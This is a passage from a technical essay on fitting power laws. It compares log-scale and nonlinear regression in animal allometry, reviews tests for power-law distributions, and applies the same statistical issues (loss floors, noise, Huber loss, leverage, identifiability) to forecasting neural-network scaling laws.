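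Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The density of $n$ independent normal errors is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is largest when the sum of squares is smallest. Solving each model for its error gives

$$\varepsilon_i = y_i - a x_i^b \quad\text{(additive)}, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \log y_i - \log a - b \log x_i \quad\text{(multiplicative)}.$$

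If the error is additive, the maximum likelihood method is nonlinear regression, which minimises the squared errors in $y$ itself. If the error is multiplicative, the maximum likelihood method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms.

The two methods weight the data differently. Suppose a curve misses by 10 percent for an animal that uses 0.1 W and for one that uses 1,000 W. On the logarithmic scale the two misses count equally. In watts they are 0.01 and 100, and nonlinear regression squares them, so the larger animal's miss counts 100 million times as heavily.

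### Returning from logarithms

To make a prediction in the original units, one raises $e$ to the height of the line. This gives $a x^b$, which is the median of $y$ at that $x$, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ is as likely to lie above 1 as below it. The mean is higher, since doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. Completing the square in the exponent gives the size of the gap:

$$\operatorname{mean}(e^{\varepsilon}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\int e^{\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2}\,d\varepsilon = e^{\sigma^2/2}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\int e^{-(\varepsilon-\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}\,d\varepsilon = e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

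Multiplying the prediction by $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$ therefore turns the median into the mean. The factor is the same at every $x$, so it changes $a$ but not the exponent. For mammals, a typical scatter of 40 to 50 percent gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.34 to 0.41 and a factor of 1.06 to 1.09. A forester who adds up predictions for thousands of trees needs the mean. For a single animal or training run, the median is a good forecast.

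### Two exponents from the same mammals

In 2008 the biologists Gary Packard and Geoffrey Birchard applied both methods to the data that Savage and colleagues had used to defend the 3/4 exponent. They used the averaged version, which reduces 626 species to 52 points, one for each narrow class of body mass. The table gives the exponents, with $R^2$, the proportion of variance explained, in brackets.

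| Data | Straight line through logarithms | Nonlinear regression |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 points | 0.737 (0.986) | 0.909 (0.997) |
| Without the elephant | 0.728 (0.985) | 0.686 (0.940) |

The elephant was nearly ten times as heavy as the next heaviest animal. Cook's distance measures how much a fit changes when one point is left out, and values above 4 are a warning. In the nonlinear regression, the elephant had a Cook's distance of about 4,600.

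Even without the elephant, neither fit met its assumptions, though this could not be seen from the high values of $R^2$. The residuals from the straight line formed a parabola, and their variance was not constant. The residuals from the nonlinear regression were not normally distributed, and their variance was not constant either.

Packard and Birchard blamed the logarithms, which they thought gave small animals too much influence, and considered the nonlinear fit the better description over the whole range. But their results show that the small animals had little influence on that fit. Nonlinear regression on the 31 classes above 260 g gave $y = 0.039\,x^{0.686}$, and adding the 20 lighter classes left the equation unchanged to three decimal places. For a 10-gram mammal, this equation predicts 0.19 W, whereas the straight line predicts 0.10 W and the quadratic of Kolokotrones and colleagues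 predicts 0.12 W.

Extrapolated to the elephant's mass, the nonlinear fit also falls far below the measured rate. It gives about 1,240 W, only slightly more than the straight line. Both fits miss mainly because a two-parameter power law cannot reproduce the curvature in the mammal data under either error model.

### The reply and the comparisons that followed

Kerkhoff and Enquist (2009), in *Multiplicative by nature*, answered that biological variation is multiplicative, so logarithms are the right scale for it. Additive error can also produce impossible values at small sizes. Ballantyne (2013), in *Evaluating model fit to determine if logarithmic transformations are necessary in allometry*, simulated data from an additive model fitted to the weasel family, and some of the simulated animals had negative metabolic rates.

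The exponent fitted to the weasel data was 1.49 under additive error and 0.74 under multiplicative error. The two models' AICs can't be compared directly, because one likelihood is a density for $y$ and the other is a density for $\log y$. Dividing the density of $\log y$ by $y$ puts both on the same scale. After this correction, Ballantyne found an AIC of 205 for the additive model and 183 for the multiplicative one, which clearly favors multiplicative error.

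Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, compared fitting a straight line to logarithms with nonlinear regression on 471 published data sets. The straight line fitted better in 69 percent of them, the two methods fitted equally well in 15 percent, and nonlinear regression fitted better in the rest. Xiao and colleagues therefore advised researchers to check the form of the error before choosing a method.

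Prediction outside the original sample is a harder test. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *The Allometry of Coarse Root Biomass*, dug up 159 trees in eastern China and related the mass of their roots to the diameter of their trunks. The exponent was 2.38 by log regression and 1.59 by nonlinear regression. They then predicted the root mass of 107 trees in a Malaysian forest, some with trunks twice as thick as any in the Chinese sample. The measured total was 8,323 kg. Log regression predicted 7,639 kg, 8 percent too low, and nonlinear regression predicted 4,352 kg, 48 percent too low. The log regression prediction included a correction factor of 1.15, without which it would have been about 20 percent too low.

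Packard continued his criticism, using a Hawaiian tree as one example. Mascaro, Litton and colleagues (2014), in *Is logarithmic transformation necessary in allometry?*, objected that he had drawn their log-based curve without the correction factor. They also showed that ordinary nonlinear regression was wrong by up to 400 percent for small trees, an error that is hard to see on a plot in kilograms. But they had also tried nonlinear regression with a variance that grows with size, and had written that it might be more reliable than the logarithmic method.

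Packard (2014), in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*, reanalysed the data sets of Xiao and colleagues and found two problems with their comparison. First, it confounded the shape of the error with its variance. The multiplicative model has a skewed error whose variance grows with size, while the additive model has a symmetric error with constant variance, so a data set with symmetric error and growing variance would favour the logarithmic method for the wrong reason. Second, AIC only ranks the candidate models, and all of them may be bad. In one set of 112 observations, the log regression easily beat ordinary nonlinear regression, with AIC scores of 1,412 and 2,155. But a power law plus a constant, with growing variance, scored 1,400, and its exponent was 0.80 instead of 0.72.

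By then, despite the titles of their papers, the two sides agreed that neither method is a safe default, that the error model should be checked against the data, and that a fit assuming constant variance in the original units can go badly wrong when the data span orders of magnitude. Packard kept the logarithmic method in his list of candidates, and Lai and colleagues wrote that the time for blanket criticism or defence of it was past. They still disagreed about how often biological error is lognormal. Packard's complaint about missing constants was a separate matter, because changing the error model cannot correct a formula with the wrong shape.

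### A loss curve with a floor

A loss curve has exactly such a constant, $E$. Suppose the loss follows

$$L = E + kC^{-\gamma},$$

where $k$ and $\gamma$ are positive. Its local exponent is

$$\frac{d\log L}{d\log C} = \frac{C}{L}\frac{dL}{dC} = \frac{C}{L}\left(-\gamma k C^{-\gamma-1}\right) = -\gamma\,\frac{kC^{-\gamma}}{L} = -\gamma\left(1-\frac{E}{L}\right).$$

Because $kC^{-\gamma} = L - E$, the slope is $\gamma$ times the share of the loss that is still reducible. With $E = 1.7$, the slope is half of $\gamma$ when the loss is 3.4 and about a fifth of $\gamma$ when the loss is 2.1. The slope approaches zero as the loss approaches $E$.

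This noiseless example fits a straight line to such a curve. The curve has $E = 1.7$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, and the ladder has five runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The line is the least-squares fit to the logarithms of the five losses. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | True loss | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.31 |
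| 10 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| 10,000 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.91 | 1.64 |

The fitted exponent is 0.051, about a third of the true $\gamma$, even though $R^2$ is 0.98. The line falls below the irreducible loss at about 50 times the compute of the largest run.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that when a quantity is a sum of power laws, the least-squares slope on logarithmic axes is a weighted average of the local exponents within the data, and the fitted line predicts too low a value everywhere beyond the data. A loss with a floor is such a sum, so its curve bends upward on logarithmic axes. The curve lies above the fitted line at the smallest and largest runs and below it in the middle, and the gap keeps growing beyond the largest run.

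Real models show the same effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without $E$ for six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out $E$ nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

If $E$ were known, subtracting it from the loss would reduce the problem to essentially a linear regression on logarithms, as Lourie and colleagues observe. But $E$ is estimated in the same fit, and small errors in it matter most for the largest runs, where little reducible loss remains. In the example, setting $E$ to 1.75 instead of 1.7 lowers the reducible loss by 3 percent for the smallest run and 12 percent for the largest, and raises the estimate of $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.16. The uncertainty can be larger with real data. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models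 with Momentum*, the fitted exponent varied between 0.048 and 0.074 depending on the bounds set for $E$.

### Noise in the runs

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) list three sources of noise in a measured loss: the order of the training data, the random initial parameters, and the finite sample of text used to measure the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the first two together in five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, and the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008 nats. At a loss of 3 nats, $\sigma$ is then about 0.003 and the correction factor $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$ is about 1.000004. Back-transformation bias, which was 15 percent for the foresters, is therefore negligible for loss curves.

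The choice between additive and multiplicative error also matters little for the total loss, which varies by a factor of only 1.6 across the ladder in the table, but it matters more after subtracting $E$. Noise of 0.008 nats is 0.5 percent of the reducible loss for the smallest run and 1.9 percent for the largest. If all runs have equal noise in nats, as Czech and colleagues assumed when simulating IsoFLOP curves, the variance of $\log(L-E)$ is about 16 times as high for the largest run as for the smallest. Least squares on these logarithms treats the variances as equal, so it gives the largest run too much weight.

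This run also has the most influence on the forecast. For a line fitted to $n$ points, the prediction at $x_\star$ is a weighted sum of the observed heights, $\hat{y}_\star = \sum_j h_j y_j$, with

$$h_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_\star - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Lourie and colleagues call $h_j$ the leverage of run $j$. For the five-run ladder and a target with 100 times the compute of the largest run, the leverages from smallest to largest run are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If the largest run's reducible loss is 2 percent too high, so is the forecast of the reducible loss. The same error in the smallest run makes the forecast 1.2 percent too low. Poor tuning can only raise a loss, so it biases the forecast upward if it affects the largest runs and downward if it affects the smallest.

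*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that adding a larger model, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, sometimes made predictions worse because the performance of large models varied more. It recommends training models of more sizes, each with its own seed, rather than repeating one size with several seeds.

### Error in the scale variable

Ordinary regression assumes that only $y$ contains error. Warton et al. (2006), in a review of line-fitting methods in biology, separate measurement error from equation error, the scatter of the true values around the line, because they call for different methods. Random measurement error in $x$ flattens the slope, multiplying it by $s_x^2/(s_x^2 + s_u^2)$, where $s_x^2$ is the variance of the true $x$ values and $s_u^2$ is the variance of the errors. If compute spans four orders of magnitude, random errors of 10 percent in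 it would flatten the slope by only about 0.1 percent.

Systematic errors are more serious, and they come from how parameters are counted. The models of Ajroldi and colleagues range from 47.6 million to 1.71 billion parameters, including an embedding table that holds a row of numbers for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. The table makes up 41 percent of the smallest model and 6 percent of the largest. The largest model is 36 times the size of the smallest if the table is counted, and 57 times if it is not. Excluding the table therefore spreads the same drop in loss over a longer range of $\log N$, which makes the exponent roughly 11 percent smaller. Neither count contains any random error, so resampling the runs would not reveal the difference.

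### Huber loss as an error model

Least squares gives the maximum likelihood estimate only when the errors are normally distributed. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, other penalties on the errors are better. Li and colleagues found that most scaling papers that state their penalty use absolute error, squared error or the Huber loss. The Huber loss corresponds to an error distribution that is normal in the middle and has heavier, exponential tails.

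How much a run influences the fit depends on the derivative of the Huber loss, which is $r$ when the residual $r$ is smaller than $\delta$ in magnitude and $\pm\delta$ when it is larger. A run with a large residual therefore has $\delta/|r|$ times the influence it would have under least squares. At $\delta = 0.001$, the value Hoffmann and colleagues used, a run that misses the fit by 2 percent has a twentieth of its least-squares influence.

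The noise determines whether this affects a few bad runs or nearly all of them. With seed noise of about 0.27 percent, as in the 300-million-parameter runs at a loss of 3 nats, about 70 percent of residuals would exceed 0.001 even around a perfect curve. The fit then behaves much like one that minimises absolute errors. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.0001, which brings the fit even closer to minimising absolute errors. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 0.05, which treats almost every ordinary run as least squares would. The thresholds of two reported Huber fits can therefore differ by a factor of 500.

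*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.000001 and kept 0.001 because it gave the best $R^2$. This criterion is doubtful because $R^2$ measures squared error on the runs already in the fit, so a threshold that gives a high $R^2$ may not forecast well. Hoffmann and colleagues had a better reason for using the same value, since they had looked at held-out runs.

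Their experience also suggests that a small $\delta$ not only guards against failed runs but also loosens the fit to the runs with the least compute. If those runs were sound, the formula was wrong at small scale and the Huber loss made the misfit harder to see. That may be acceptable at small scale, far from the target, but it is dangerous at large scale, where a run that departs from the curve may be the first evidence of a bend and the loss reduces its influence just as it would for a crashed run.

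Plotting the residuals against scale helps distinguish failed runs, which leave isolated points, from a wrong formula, which leaves a pattern. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), the average residuals from a Chinchilla fit traced a clear curve against model size for some groups of runs. Adding a curvature term to the formula reduced the residuals to about the variation expected between repeated runs.

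## When data that look like a power law are weak evidence for one

Many reported power laws have little evidence behind them beyond a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes and a high $R^2$. The best-known criticism of relying on such evidence concerns power-law distributions, which are different from the power-law relations discussed so far.

A relation gives one quantity as a function of another, as Kleiber's law gives metabolic rate as a function of mass. A distribution describes how often a single quantity takes each value. In a power-law distribution, the probability density is $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, so very large values are rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution. For example, city populations may follow a power-law distribution, and a city's economic output may follow a power-law relation to its population, but neither implies the other.

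Scaling laws are relations, not distributions, so only some of the criticisms apply to them. One that doesn't apply concerns the use of least squares to estimate a distribution's exponent. Researchers have often done this by fitting a straight line to the bar heights of a histogram on logarithmic axes. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, tested the method on 50 sets of 10,000 random numbers from a distribution with an exponent of 2.5. The average estimate was 1.59, or 1.78 when the bars widened with size. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The error in the line fits comes from the tail, where most bars are empty. Zero has no logarithm, so the empty bars are left out, and the remaining ones lie too high and flatten the line.

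Each point on a loss curve is a separate measurement at a scale the experimenter chose, rather than a histogram bar or one of a set of probabilities that must add up to 1. Regression is designed for such data. Shalizi (2011) points out in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* that least squares on logarithms gives consistent estimates for a relation even when the errors are not normal, though the usual standard errors may then be wrong. The criticism that still applies to loss curves is that a good fit may not distinguish a power law from other curves.

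### Testing a power-law distribution

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, set out a procedure for testing such claims. It assumes that the power law holds only above a lower cutoff $x_{\min}$, since few real quantities follow one at every size. Above the cutoff the density is

$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

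so the log-likelihood of $n$ observations is

$$n\left[\ln(\alpha-1) - \alpha m - \ln x_{\min}\right],$$

where $m$ is the average of $\ln(x_i/x_{\min})$ over the observations.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{m},$$

with a standard error of about $(\hat\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$.

To choose the cutoff, one fits $\alpha$ at each candidate value and picks the candidate with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. Setting the cutoff too low includes data that don't follow the power law, and setting it too high discards useful data.

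Clauset and colleagues then use the same distance to test the fit. They generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each one, and count how many lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. If the proportion, called the p-value, is 0.1 or less, they rule out the power law. Each artificial data set must be refitted because a curve usually lies closer to the data it was fitted to than the true curve does, and the distance for the real data is also measured from a fitted curve.

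A power law that passes may still fit worse than some other distribution. The last step therefore computes the log-likelihood ratio

$$\mathcal{R} = \ln\frac{p_1(x_1)}{p_2(x_1)} + \dots + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_2(x_n)},$$

where $p_1$ is the power law and $p_2$ is the rival. A positive value favours the power law. But chance alone makes $\mathcal{R}$ vary by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual terms, so a value that is small by comparison decides nothing. The most troublesome rival is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal, which arises when many independent factors multiply.

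Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. The test ruled out seven, including earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Of the 17 that passed, six fitted better with an added exponential factor that makes the largest sizes much rarer, and ten were also plausibly described by other distributions. They rated the evidence "good" for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Even that rating seems generous, because the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive there too (p = 0.69). The power law fitted clearly better than the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files sent over the web.

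A power law can pass a goodness-of-fit test and still fit worse than a rival. For solar flares, the power law's p-value was 1.00, the highest possible, yet a power law with an exponential factor fitted clearly better. Passing the test is also weak evidence when the sample is small. In simulations with 100 observations or fewer, data from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed as power laws.

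Each step has a counterpart for a scaling ladder. Choosing the lower cutoff corresponds to leaving out the smallest models. This may be justified, but dropping runs until the rest look straight also removes the range over which a bend could show. Testing the fit corresponds to comparing the residuals with the variation between random seeds. The likelihood ratio corresponds to fitting other formulas to the same runs, a step that scaling papers can also omit.

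### What a high $R^2$ can hide

A smooth curve that is not a power law can still look straight on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude. In the 2004 blog post *Speaking Truth to Power About Weblogs*, Shalizi drew 10,000 numbers from a lognormal distribution and kept the 5,112 that were 1 or more. He plotted their cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes, where it covered four orders of magnitude, and fitted a straight line, which had an $R^2$ of 0.962. When he replaced the sample with the exact lognormal probabilities, $R^2$ rose to 0.994.

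The post also analyses the number of links to political weblogs, for which a straight line had an $R^2$ of 0.898. The log-likelihood was about −18,482 for the power law and −17,218 for the lognormal, a difference of over 1,200. A difference of 5 would already make the data about 150 times as probable under the lognormal as under the power law.

Power-law relations between two variables have the same problem, and Shalizi's paper on cities is a clear example. Earlier work had claimed that a city's total output $Y$ grows as a power of its population $N$. For 366 American metropolitan areas in 2006, Shalizi found an exponent of 1.12, with a 95 percent interval of 1.10 to 1.15, and an $R^2$ of 0.96. Dividing by $N$ gives the equivalent claim that output per person grows as $N^{0.12}$, but the $R^2$ for output per person was only 0.24.

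Most of the apparent fit came from the fact that more people produce more. If output per person, $y$, were completely independent of population, then $\ln Y = \ln N + \ln y$ would be a sum of two independent terms, and a line of slope 1 would have

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\ln N)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ln N)+\operatorname{Var}(\ln y)},$$

which is 0.94 for these cities. The power law raised it by 0.02.

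The power law also fitted about as well as the alternatives. For the logarithm of output per person, the typical error was 0.232 for the power law, 0.234 for logarithmic growth and 0.229 for a logistic curve, which levels off in large cities. Shalizi then simulated cities from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to their total output. The median exponent was 1.12, with a range of 1.10 to 1.15, and the $R^2$ was 0.96, all the same as for the real cities. When he allowed for the shares of four specialised industries, such as finance, the effect of population vanished. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) notes that output per person can rise with population for statistical reasons alone, because wages are lognormally distributed. A large city is more likely to contain the few very high earners who pull up an average.

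Approach 2 of Hoffmann and colleagues plots the optimal model size $N^*$ against compute $C$, a common plot in neural scaling that has a similar weakness. Since $C \approx 6ND$, we can write $N^* = \sqrt{C/(6\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Suppose $\rho$ had no trend and scattered by a factor of two either way. With nine evenly spaced budgets over the paper's range of compute, a line of slope 0.5 would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.89. Plotting $\rho$ against compute removes this built-in trend and would show much more clearly whether $\rho$ changes with scale.

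### Range and mechanism

In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter complained in *Science* that reported power laws usually rest on too little data and too limited an understanding of mechanisms. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* objects to the article and quotes its claim that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. That claim is too strong if it refers to the 24 data sets, since the test ruled out a power law for only seven of them. But passing the test was weak evidence for a power law, as Shalizi argued in his reply to *Rah Power Laws*, *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012). Forecasts of enormous disasters depend on the shape of the tail, and for fires, solar flares, earthquakes and wars, the rival distributions fitted better than the pure power law (only slightly for wars).

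A common rule of thumb requires a straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Scaling ladders can span that range in compute but not in loss. In the worked example based on the refitted Chinchilla law, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, so reducing it a hundredfold would take $100^{1/0.178}$, or more than a hundred billion, times as much compute. The rule is probably too strict for training runs, because their low noise makes even a short range informative. A short range was less informative for Shalizi's cities, where output per person varied only about fivefold and the scatter around the curve was more than 20 percent.

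The requirement for a mechanism is harder to meet, partly because very different processes can produce the same curve, as psychologists found with learning curves.

### How averaging exponentials produces a power law

People get faster at a task with practice, with the largest gains at first. For decades psychologists described this with a power law of practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged it in 2000 with 40 data sets from 475 people in 24 experiments. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an exponential curve described more than 80 percent of the individual cases better, but averaging favoured the power law. A later study, *Refining the Law of Practice*, supported a delayed exponential in a clear majority of the experimental tasks.

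The effect of averaging follows from a short calculation. Suppose each person's remaining room for improvement after practice $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, and the rate $r$ varies between people according to a gamma distribution,

$$f(r) = \frac{b^k}{\Gamma(k)}\,r^{k-1}e^{-br}.$$

Here $k$ sets the shape of the distribution, $b$ sets its scale, and $\Gamma(k)$ makes the total probability 1. The average over people is

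$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt} f(r)\,dr = \frac{b^k}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^\infty r^{k-1}e^{-(b+t)r}\,dr = \frac{b^k}{(b+t)^k} = \left(1+\frac{t}{b}\right)^{-k}.$$

When $t$ is much larger than $b$, this is a power law with exponent $-k$, although no individual in the group follows one. Fast learners finish early, so the average increasingly depends on slow ones. With $k = b = 1$, the average at $t = 9$ is 0.1, while a person with the mean rate of 1 has only 0.0001 left. The exponent depends on how many very slow learners there are, so any distribution of rates that behaves like $r^{k-1}$ near zero gives the same power law at large $t$.

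Forgetting data show a similar pattern. In *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, the typical error for individuals was 31 percent larger with a power function than with an exponential, but the difference was negligible for a single curve through all 921 data points. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* fits four sets of memory data with $(1+\mu t)^{-a}$, the same formula as the gamma average, and with a formula built from two exponentials. The first had an average $R^2$ of 0.987 and an average AIC of −22.0, and the second had 0.996 and −23.5, so neither had a clear advantage. Averages can also hide sudden changes. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that several power laws joined together described 25,280 individual curves better than a single power law did.

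Anderson (1999) mentions an earlier observation by Heathcote and Mewhort that most power-law fits to practice data had left out the floor, the constant that response times approach, and that exponentials might fit better once it was included. The same mistake nearly halved the exponent for the Pythia models.

A language model's loss is an average over many tokens that differ in difficulty. With more data, the loss on some tokens may fall exponentially, while the loss on others may drop suddenly when the model learns a particular fact. The average can still follow a power law if enough tokens are learned slowly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes a family of theories that work this way, with a set of separate tasks whose importance follows a power law. A smooth law for the average therefore does not guarantee that any single ability will improve smoothly.

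The distribution of rates also matters for extrapolation. The average over gamma-distributed rates stays a power law forever only because the distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the slowest rate were $r_{\min} > 0$, the average would eventually fall exponentially, at $t$ well beyond $1/r_{\min}$. Shorter runs could look just like the start of a power law that never ends. The mix of rates also depends on the text used to measure the loss, so the exponent can differ between texts.

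### Rival formulas for neural loss

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* is unusual in comparing the power law with an alternative. It trained small transformers to predict random walks, which are sequences made by moving from node to node of a graph. In the simplest case, the graph had 8,192 nodes joined by random links, so neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed a power law plus a constant in both model size and the amount of data.

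The alternative formula was an exponential plus a constant, $a + be^{-cx}$. The table shows its average squared error divided by the power law's.

| Training data | As model size varied | As data varied |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random network | 6.6 | 24 |
| Artificial text, each token depending only on the previous one | 56 | 390 |
| Text written by a one-layer transformer | 22 | 60 |
| Natural text, two-layer models | 11 | 53 |
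| Natural text, four-layer models | 9 | 6 |

The paper summarizes the power law's advantage as 50 to 100 times for data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times for model size, but the averages for individual experiments vary more widely than that. The power law fit better in every comparison in this table, by similar margins on random walks and natural text.

This is good evidence against an exponential, but an exponential is easy to rule out. It has one characteristic scale, $1/c$, and most of its decline happens within about a factor of ten of that scale, so it cannot match a gradual decline over several orders of magnitude. Clauset and colleagues could likewise rule out the exponential in 21 of their 24 cases, but they could not rule out the lognormal in 23. A curve whose local exponent changes slowly would be a more plausible alternative to the neural power law.

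The random-walk results also weaken the popular explanation that scaling laws come from power laws already present in language, such as word frequencies. Those power laws may well affect the exponent, but the loss can follow a power law without them. For example, a learner that estimates each transition probability on the network by counting past steps has an expected loss of about $E + B/D$, a power law with exponent 1 that comes from sampling error alone.

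The same study also fitted more flexible models, neural-network and kernel regressions that assume no particular formula, to the 240 original Chinchilla runs. In random splits that held back a fifth of the runs, both had roughly half the squared error of the Chinchilla law. Fitting a separate curve for each model size gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the Chinchilla law uses one exponent for all sizes. So the law is not exact even within its own data. However, the held-back runs lay among the fitted ones, and there is no particular reason to expect a flexible regression to predict accurately beyond that range.

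Videau and colleagues tested the form of the law more directly. The Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size and data, $L = f(N) + g(D) + E$, so the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$ must be zero whatever $f$ and $g$ are. They estimated this derivative from the measured losses and found it nonzero everywhere on the grid and mostly negative, which means that extra data helps a large model more than separate terms allow. Kaplan and colleagues' older formula has this kind of coupling. Adding it to the Chinchilla law, by raising the sum of the two terms to a single fitted power, changed $R^2$ little but sometimes changed the forecasts a great deal.

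On their own grid of 134 runs, the Chinchilla law had an $R^2$ of 0.992 and the coupled version had 0.998. On three larger runs outside the grid, the average error was 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla law and 0.7 percent for the coupled version. The improvement was much smaller on Farseer, another group's grid, where the errors on the largest runs were 2.5 and 2.3 percent. The two forms did about equally well on the original Chinchilla measurements. Three runs are not many, but the mixed derivative gives an independent reason to think the coupling is real, at least on the grid where they measured it.

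### When a wrong formula still predicts well

In another post, *So You Think You Have a Power Law* (2007), Shalizi advises researchers to ask whether they care about the exact form. Often it doesn't matter. For example, the Chinchilla law was off by only about 0.8 percent on average within the grids of Videau and colleagues, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

A simple formula can also extrapolate well if the target continues in the same direction as the runs. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each of 14 groups. Near the optimal ratio, a power law in compute plus a constant, fitted separately to each group, had an average error of 0.77 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for the coupled law, which was fitted to all groups at once, and 3.47 percent for the Chinchilla law.

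The algebra shows why the one-variable law did so well. Write the coupled law with a fitted power $q$, and set $D = \rho N$ for a fixed ratio $\rho$:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\rho^{\beta}N^{\beta}}\right)^{q}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the second term is a constant times $N^{-\alpha q}$. The loss is then exactly a power law plus a constant, and the fit cannot separate the coupling from the exponent. At a fixed ratio, compute is proportional to $N^2$, so the loss is also a power law in compute plus a constant. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.32 and 0.39, close enough for the simple law to work. A laboratory that changed its ratio could not use that law to predict the effect.

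Distance matters as well. Suppose $\log L$ curves gently, with a constant second derivative $c$ in log compute, and the runs are spread evenly over a distance $w$ on either side of the ladder's centre. The curved part of $\log L$ is $cx^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance from the centre. Least squares replaces it by its average over the ladder, $cw^2/6$, so a straight line misses by

$$\frac{c}{2}\left(x^2 - \frac{w^2}{3}\right).$$

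At the largest run, where $x = w$, the miss is $cw^2/3$. If the fitted runs span a factor of 1,000 in compute, the miss is 3.7 times as large at ten times the largest run's compute, and 13 times as large at 1,000 times its compute. A bend that causes a 0.3 percent miss at the largest run, about the variation between random seeds, would therefore cause a miss of 1.1 percent at ten times the compute and 3.9 percent at 1,000 times.

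## Why fits that agree on the data disagree at larger scale

A scaling law can have the right form and still forecast badly, because the training runs may not determine its parameters. Identifiability is the extent to which data can distinguish one set of parameter values from another. It depends on both the formula and the ladder of runs, so one ladder may determine a formula's parameters well while another barely constrains them.

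### Two curves through one ladder

The table compares two settings of the curve $L = E + kC^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute in units of the smallest run and the ladder of runs covers three orders of magnitude. The first setting, from the earlier example, has $E = 1.7$, $k = 1.7$ and $\gamma = 0.15$. The second has $E = 1.585$, $k = 1.808$ and $\gamma = 0.135$. The table divides the difference between the two curves into the parts due to each parameter, changing $E$ first, then $k$, then $\gamma$.

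| Compute | First curve | Second curve | Lower $E$ | Larger $k$ | Smaller $\gamma$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.400 | 3.393 | −0.115 | +0.108 | 0 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 2.904 | 2.910 | −0.115 | +0.076 | +0.045 | +0.006 |
| 100 | 2.552 | 2.556 | −0.115 | +0.054 | +0.065 | +0.004 |
| 1,000 | 2.303 | 2.297 | −0.115 | +0.038 | +0.070 | −0.007 |
| 300,000 | 1.956 | 1.914 | −0.115 | +0.016 | +0.057 | −0.042 |

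On the ladder, the curves never differ by more than 0.007 nats, less than the standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds in the 300-million-parameter runs. The lower $E$ shifts the whole curve down. The larger $k$ offsets this shift mainly at small compute, and the smaller $\gamma$ offsets it at large compute by making the reducible loss fall more slowly.

As compute grows, the correction due to $k$ shrinks steadily toward zero. The correction due to $\gamma$ peaks at a compute of about 1,100, just past the largest run, and then also shrinks toward zero, but the difference in $E$ remains. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves are 0.042 nats apart, six times their largest difference on the ladder, and the gap approaches 0.115 as compute increases further. The second curve reaches a loss of 1.914 at a compute of 300,000 and the first at about 990,000, so their forecasts of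 the compute needed differ by a factor of 3.3.

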